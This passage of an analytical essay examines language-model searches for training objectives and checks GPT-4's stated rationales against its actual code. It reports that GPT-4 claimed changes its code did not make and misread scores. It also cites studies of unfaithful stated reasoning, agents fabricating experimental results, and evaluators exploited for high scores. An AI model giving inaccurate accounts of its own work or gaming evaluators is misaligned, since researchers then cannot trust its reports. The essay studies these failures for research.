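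Feedback helped the models succeed more often but did not widen the range of algorithms they recovered. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 per cent of attempts without feedback on its failures and 36.6 per cent with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered ten algorithms in both cases. If models that propose objectives behave in the same way, better feedback would help them more reliably find objectives they can already find, but not necessarily others.

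Unlearning can leave traces of an algorithm behind, in which case a recovery is partly memory. Dijkstra's algorithm was among the hardest to remove. Gemma's answers still showed knowledge of it in about a quarter of the test questions, and the model then recovered it in 88.3 per cent of attempts. Unlearning can also damage other abilities. After Gemma unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in decompressing text, its score on the AIME25 maths competition fell from 82.2 to 45.6 per cent. Its failure to reinvent that algorithm may therefore reflect weaker reasoning as well as missing knowledge.

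Zhao and colleagues also ran a milder test that left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing an algorithm's name. It included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Success rates fell by 23.2 percentage points on average, although the models still solved 92.5 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 98.8 per cent without the restriction. The names evidently help a model retrieve what it has learned. A prompt that mentions "binary classification losses" or PPO may similarly help a model that proposes objectives, even if the prompt contains no formula.

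Removing an objective from a model's knowledge would be harder than removing Dijkstra's algorithm. DPO could perhaps be removed as a named method, but the logistic function inside it appears throughout statistics and machine learning, and removing that too would damage much of what the model needs to design any loss. The result would also be harder to score. A shortest-path program can be scored by whether it passes its tests in time, but many losses perform about as well as DPO, so a model that never found DPO might still have found something just as good.

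### New results from known parts

Sygkounas and colleagues call their own algorithms recombinations and attribute this partly to how they set up the search and partly to the language model's limits. They expect better models to write more complex and specialized rules. The choice of model plausibly matters, since GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus differed greatly in their experiments.

An objective can be important even if it only recombines known ideas. DPO combined a known solution to the KL-penalized reward problem with the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. GRPO kept PPO's clip and replaced the value network with a group average. Both methods changed how researchers train language models, though all of their parts already existed.

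Language-model systems have also gone beyond published results in other fields. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a coding agent that directs its own search using a database of past attempts. It matched or improved the best published result on all eleven standard tasks in its comparison, and improved the best published bound on the first autocorrelation inequality, a mathematical problem. An agent can't beat the best published result just by retrieving it. The same project found that several evaluators used in earlier work could be exploited to get high scores, so some records set by earlier systems may need checking.

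Mathematics provides a much stronger example. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, and formalizes the exponent in the proof checker Lean. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent only to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so the system could not have retrieved 9/4 from the literature.

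Strassen's method began this line of research in 1969, and none of Zhao and colleagues' small models reinvented it without hints. The contrast with OpenAI's system is partly due to scale, since that system was far more capable, and partly due to access, since it could build on what people had learned since Strassen. Results from small models with part of their knowledge removed are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can do with all of their knowledge.

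The proof refutes the general claim that language models can only return what they have read. It doesn't show that they can find better objectives, because the two kinds of result need different tests. A proof checker can verify a proof line by line, and a correct proof stays correct. Testing an objective means training a model with it, which takes hours and gives a noisy score, and any advantage may disappear on a larger model or another dataset. A language model that is strong at mathematics could prove that a loss is calibrated, or notice a missing minus sign before training, but there is no known theorem for predicting which of two calibrated losses will train the better chatbot.

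Peng and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4, and still found no variant that beat GRPO on new problems. The variants' first-stage scores differed by only a few problems, so even a very inventive proposer would have had little evidence of which variants were better.

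## What readable code and stated rationales reveal

Searching for objectives with a language model usually produces readable code and a rationale, the proposer's explanation for its candidate. People often call such objectives interpretable, which can mean that a person can read the code, that someone has correctly described what the code does to a model in training, or that someone has correctly explained why this raises the model's scores. Readable code makes the description and the explanation easier to work out, but it doesn't guarantee either.

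### Stated purposes and actual code

Lu and colleagues published a log of one complete search, with GPT-4's "thought" for each candidate printed next to the code. The table compares thought and code for six of the 18 proposals. The third column comes from working through the code, not from the paper.

| No. | GPT-4's stated purpose | What the code does | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Penalize confident mistakes more | Ignores every pair that the policy ranks correctly | 7.519 |
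| 5 | Move from logistic to hinge loss during training | Moves as ρ rises, at any stage of training | 7.669 |
| 11 | Favour the policy's recent decisions | Favours whichever pair comes last in the batch | 7.872 |
| 12 | Discount pairs that are heavily mismatched with the reference | Halves the weight of every pair with a negative ρ, however small | 7.941 |
| 15 | Keep the policy close to the reference on chosen answers | Cancels the policy out of the formula | failed the tests |
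| 18 | Tie the loss to the policy's certainty | Is already at its minimum before training | 7.331 |

No. 2 takes a little algebra. Let a be the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, and b the same difference under the reference model, so that ρ = a − b. GPT-4 subtracted a margin of |a| − |b|, which leaves

a − |a| − b + |b|

When the policy ranks the pair correctly, a is positive and a − |a| is zero. The remaining terms depend only on the reference model, so the gradient is zero. A pair that the starting model already ranks correctly therefore never contributes to training, and any other pair stops contributing once the policy finds both answers equally likely. After the low score, GPT-4 suggested that the margin had introduced "too much variability or penalization", but for correctly ranked pairs the loss had no penalty that training could reduce.

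No. 18 multiplies a logistic loss by the policy's average distance from the reference model. Neither factor can be negative, and the distance is zero at the start, so the loss begins at zero and cannot go lower. Apart from rounding errors, there is no loss for training to reduce. The fitness of 7.331, the second lowest in the log, is therefore probably close to the score of the starting model without any preference training.

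No. 14, the first triplet loss, failed with an error about a missing value, probably because the code never used the policy's log-probability for the rejected answer, so a test that looked for its gradient found none. GPT-4 described the revision, No. 15, as having "added checks" for missing values, but the code has no such checks and still ignores the rejected answer. It also subtracts one distance from another, and the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer cancels because it appears in both. The loss therefore could not have trained anything, though No. 15 actually failed because it returned one average for the batch, which was the wrong shape. In the next attempt, a line that averages over the whole batch carries the comment "Maintain loss shape as per input", although averaging removes that shape.

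### Misread scores and a useful mistake

GPT-4 also misread some of the results. It wrote that No. 1, at 7.709, had "outperformed the hinge and ipo losses", which had scored 7.881 and 7.84. It then wrote that No. 3, at 7.738, had "slightly outperformed the baseline logistic log loss", which had scored 7.888. The correct numbers were in the conversation both times. After the second error, GPT-4 proposed two more candidates that mixed the logistic and hinge losses.

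GPT-4's explanations were flexible enough to fit almost any score. Objective No. 7 gave more weight to pairs that the policy ranked badly. It scored below DPO, but GPT-4 concluded that "prioritizing hard examples has some merit". Objective No. 12, later named PADLL, gave such pairs less weight, and GPT-4 called this "a promising direction". Both conclusions could be right if the details of the objectives matter enough, but the two scores don't test either conclusion.

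GPT-4's diagnosis of No. 5 is better. It suggested that the switch between the loss's two curves "was too aggressive", and the code supports this. GPT-4 had left β out of the blending weight, as it did in DiscoPOP, and the first update is reversed in the same way. Around ρ = 0, No. 5 and DiscoPOP are almost the same curve. But DiscoPOP scored 7.916, about 0.25 more than No. 5, so the abrupt switch may not be what held No. 5 back, and No. 5's score alone could not show whether it was.

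A wrong rationale can still lead to a good candidate. GPT-4's rationale for No. 11 was to favour "more recent decisions made by the policy", but the policy makes no decisions in this kind of training, because the answers come from a fixed dataset. The code instead weighted the two pairs on each GPU by their order alone, at about 47 and 53 per cent. GPT-4 interpreted the score of 7.872 as evidence that recency helps and tried to refine the idea by making the weights depend on the policy's performance. This produced PADLL, a formula GPT-4 might not otherwise have tried and the only candidate in the log that beat DPO.

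### Names and comments

DBAQL, the loss with the highest score in the search, is named partly for a quantile, which is a value below which a given share of the data falls (the median is one example). Its code calculates the quantile as `moving_quantile`, and a comment describes it as adaptive, but deleting that line would not change any loss value or gradient. A reader who trusted the name would wrongly credit the quantile for the score.

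Two other losses, AQL and AQFL, do use a "quantile", but the variable isn't a quantile of ρ. If the two pairs on a GPU have ρ values of 10 and 20, the median is 15, but the code for AQL gives 0.505 and the code for AQFL gives 0.05. AQL starts from 0.5, the rank of the median, and subtracts it from ρ as if it were a value of ρ. The code also recalculates the variable from scratch for every batch, so its updates don't accumulate over time.

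A comment in DiscoPOP describes the blending weight as based on "log ratio magnitudes", but the weight also depends on the sign. It is 0.993 at ρ = 5 and 0.007 at ρ = −5. PADLL, the "performance adaptive decay" loss, contains nothing that decays over time. CELL, the simplest of the seven losses, has the most accurate name and comments.

People make similar errors when they describe readable code. In Lu and colleagues' formula for AQL, one term averages σ over the batch, while GPT-4's code applies σ to the average. Their formula for AQFL has a bracket in a different place from the code. The numerical effect is small, but the researchers based their film-review code on the formulas, so those runs may have used slightly different losses from the chat runs. Anyone can find these discrepancies because the paper prints both the formulas and the code.

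### Rating interpretability

Goldie and colleagues compared ways to discover reinforcement learning algorithms and rated the interpretability of neural networks as bad, formulas fitted to those networks as medium, and language-model proposals as good. They state that these ratings are subjective.

The fitted formulas came from symbolic distillation, in which an evolutionary search looks for a formula that reproduces a trained network's outputs. The researchers marked these formulas down because they contain many constants, which can obscure what the formulas do. They rated language-model proposals higher partly because the model generates a plain-text explanation along with each proposal. They therefore gave credit for having an explanation, but did not report checking whether the explanations were correct.

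The difference in readability is real, but some algebra narrows it. The formula fitted to the drift network from the Ant search is a tangle of nested functions and constants. Writing L for log q, it simplifies to

D = [ tanh(tanh²(L)) + 0.98 · L² ] / M

M = max( tanh(0.19 · |A|), max(0.50 − A, 1 − q, 0.53) / 1.28 )

M is never below 0.41, and the top line is never negative. At q = 1, the top line and its slope are both zero. The formula therefore meets all three conditions for a drift function. Near q = 1, it penalizes a change about 2.8 times as strongly when the advantage is 1 as when it is −1.

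The fitted formula from the MinAtar search fails one of the conditions because its slope at q = 1 and an advantage of 1 is about 0.57 instead of zero. It therefore weakens the push towards a good action from the first update. These properties follow from the printed formulas, whose constants the paper rounds to two significant figures.

The fitted formulas were also longer than necessary. The fitting software could have balanced accuracy against simplicity, but the researchers always chose the most accurate formula because it trained better agents. Even a network can be partly understood if it has few inputs. A drift function depends only on the probability ratio and the advantage, so the researchers could plot the gradients of every version, including the networks, and they noticed that the language model's functions often resembled the learned ones. Plotting would not work for LPG, which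 has about 200,000 parameters and processes sequences of inputs.

Researchers could rate readability less subjectively by showing people a function, asking which way it would push an action's probability in a few specific cases, and measuring their accuracy and speed. Removing the names and comments for half the readers would show whether these help or mislead.

### The lessons POISE drew from its runs

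Xia and colleagues draw general design principles from the reflections in POISE's archive. The table shows the changes behind five of them, with overall scores and the number of AIME25 problems solved out of 30.

| Lesson | Change | Overall score | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability alone does not improve hard tasks | RF-GRPO to BN-GRPO | 48.1 to 44.2 | 10 to 8 |
| Amplify rare successes | BN-GRPO to AV-GRPO | 44.2 to 50.9 | 8 to 11 |
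| Leave badly formatted answers out of the average | AV-GRPO to VM-AV-GRPO | 50.9 to 52.5 | 11 to 13 |
| Do not push away from all failures equally | FA-GRPO to DFR-GRPO | 49.9 to 49.0 | 11 to 10 |
| Reward brevity only in correct answers | PR-GRPO to CDA-GRPO | 49.4 to 49.0 | 11 to 9 |

The last two lessons come from corrections that lowered the overall score. Both corrected algorithms did better on the four tests other than AIME24 and AIME25, so the lower overall scores don't refute the lessons. But the differences are too small to confirm them, since each score comes from a single training run.

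The best algorithm, VM-AV-GRPO, also breaks some of the rules. POISE attributed the unstable format of FA-GRPO's answers to combining fixed penalties with normalized advantages, but VM-AV-GRPO also combines them, using a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers and normalized advantages for the rest. Another rule is that penalties for failure should generally not depend on length, to avoid favouring short, uninformative answers. VM-AV-GRPO makes them depend on length, although in a way that favours longer answers. Xia and colleagues could reasonably reply that the details differ, but a rule with so many exceptions is hard to test.

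They report no experiment that removes a single component from a winning algorithm and keeps everything else, so their explanations remain hypotheses, as they acknowledge. Training curves add some information to the scores. For example, a curve can show that formatting errors rose during a run, but the curve alone can't show which of several simultaneous changes was responsible. Even the description of "analytic-variance scaling" is misleading, because the method gives the same scale as ordinary GRPO.

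Removing components can show that a plausible explanation for them is wrong, as it did for two parts of the evolved poker rule VAD-CFR and for GRPO's clip and probability ratio.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A rationale that describes the objective correctly may still be unfaithful, because it can leave out what led the model to propose that objective, and a faithful rationale can be wrong about the objective.

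In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. By analogy, a proposer that copies a loss from a paper it has read might present it as a response to the last score. The experiment used older models and a different task, so the percentages don't carry over to today's proposers.

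The role of the visible thought also depends on the model. GPT-4 wrote its thought before the code, so the thought could influence the code. The reasoning model o3-mini reasons privately before it replies, so its visible thought may be a summary written after it has chosen a function.

Reports written by research agents may also describe experiments that the code did not run. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 open-ended machine learning research tasks, found that coding agents often produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, in about 80 per cent of cases in one test. Later agents are much better programmers, but readers still need the code and logs to check a report.

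### How to test a rationale

A fair test of a rationale starts with a falsifiable prediction written down before the runs. GPT-4's rationale for PADLL was that badly ranked pairs may be "outliers or errors". If so, PADLL's lead over DPO should grow when researchers flip some of the preference labels. They can also easily test PADLL without its weighting, because PADLL with equal weights is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9.

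A third version should halve the weight of pairs with a positive ρ instead. If GPT-4's rationale is right, this version will do worse than DPO, especially with flipped labels. If it does as well as PADLL, the rationale is wrong, even if both versions beat DPO. Training the three losses on clean and on flipped labels, with eight seeds each, would take 48 runs. At 4 GPU-hours per run, that is 192 GPU-hours, less than half the training time of the original search.

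To test validity masking, researchers could train VM-AV-GRPO with and without the mask, leaving its smoothing, length rule and control of randomness in place. According to the rationale, the mask should matter in groups that mix badly formatted answers with wrong but properly formatted ones, and make little difference once the model rarely breaks the format. A quick first check would be to count such groups in the existing training records, if they were kept. If there were few, masking could not explain much of the gain.

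### What readable code is good for

The errors above are also evidence that readable code is useful, since anyone can find them without training a model. Entries 2, 10 and 18 in the 2024 log each used a full training run, about 12 GPU-hours in total, although a brief check of their gradients would have revealed the faults.

Reading the code can also explain a failure more specifically. Goldie and colleagues suggest that o3-mini failed with the OPEN optimizer because it could not use the unfamiliar inputs correctly. The best function from the Ant search has ten commented steps. One multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth, which runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the last layer never learns. Another divides by a measure of a neuron's activity plus a tiny constant, so the update for an inactive neuron becomes ten million times larger.

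The best function from the MinAtar search adds noise, described in a comment as "small stochastic noise", without scaling it by the learning rate. Over the roughly 39,000 updates in a MinAtar run, the noise would shift each parameter by a standard deviation of about 0.57 if nothing counteracted it. That is several times the usual starting size of a weight in a layer of 64 units. Any of these faults could ruin training. Fixing them one at a time and rerunning the agents would show which ones did.

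Researchers can also analyze a formula mathematically in ways they cannot analyze a large network. They can prove that a loss is calibrated, notice that two losses have the same gradient, or find the value of β at which a calculation overflows. Lu and colleagues found the inconsistent use of β in their losses by reading the code, not by looking at the scores.

Part of this review could be automatic. Before training, a program could calculate the gradient on a few example pairs and flag any loss that starts flat or favours the rejected answer. This would have caught Nos. 5, 10 and 18. It would also have flagged DiscoPOP, so a person should probably review flagged candidates instead of the program rejecting them automatically.
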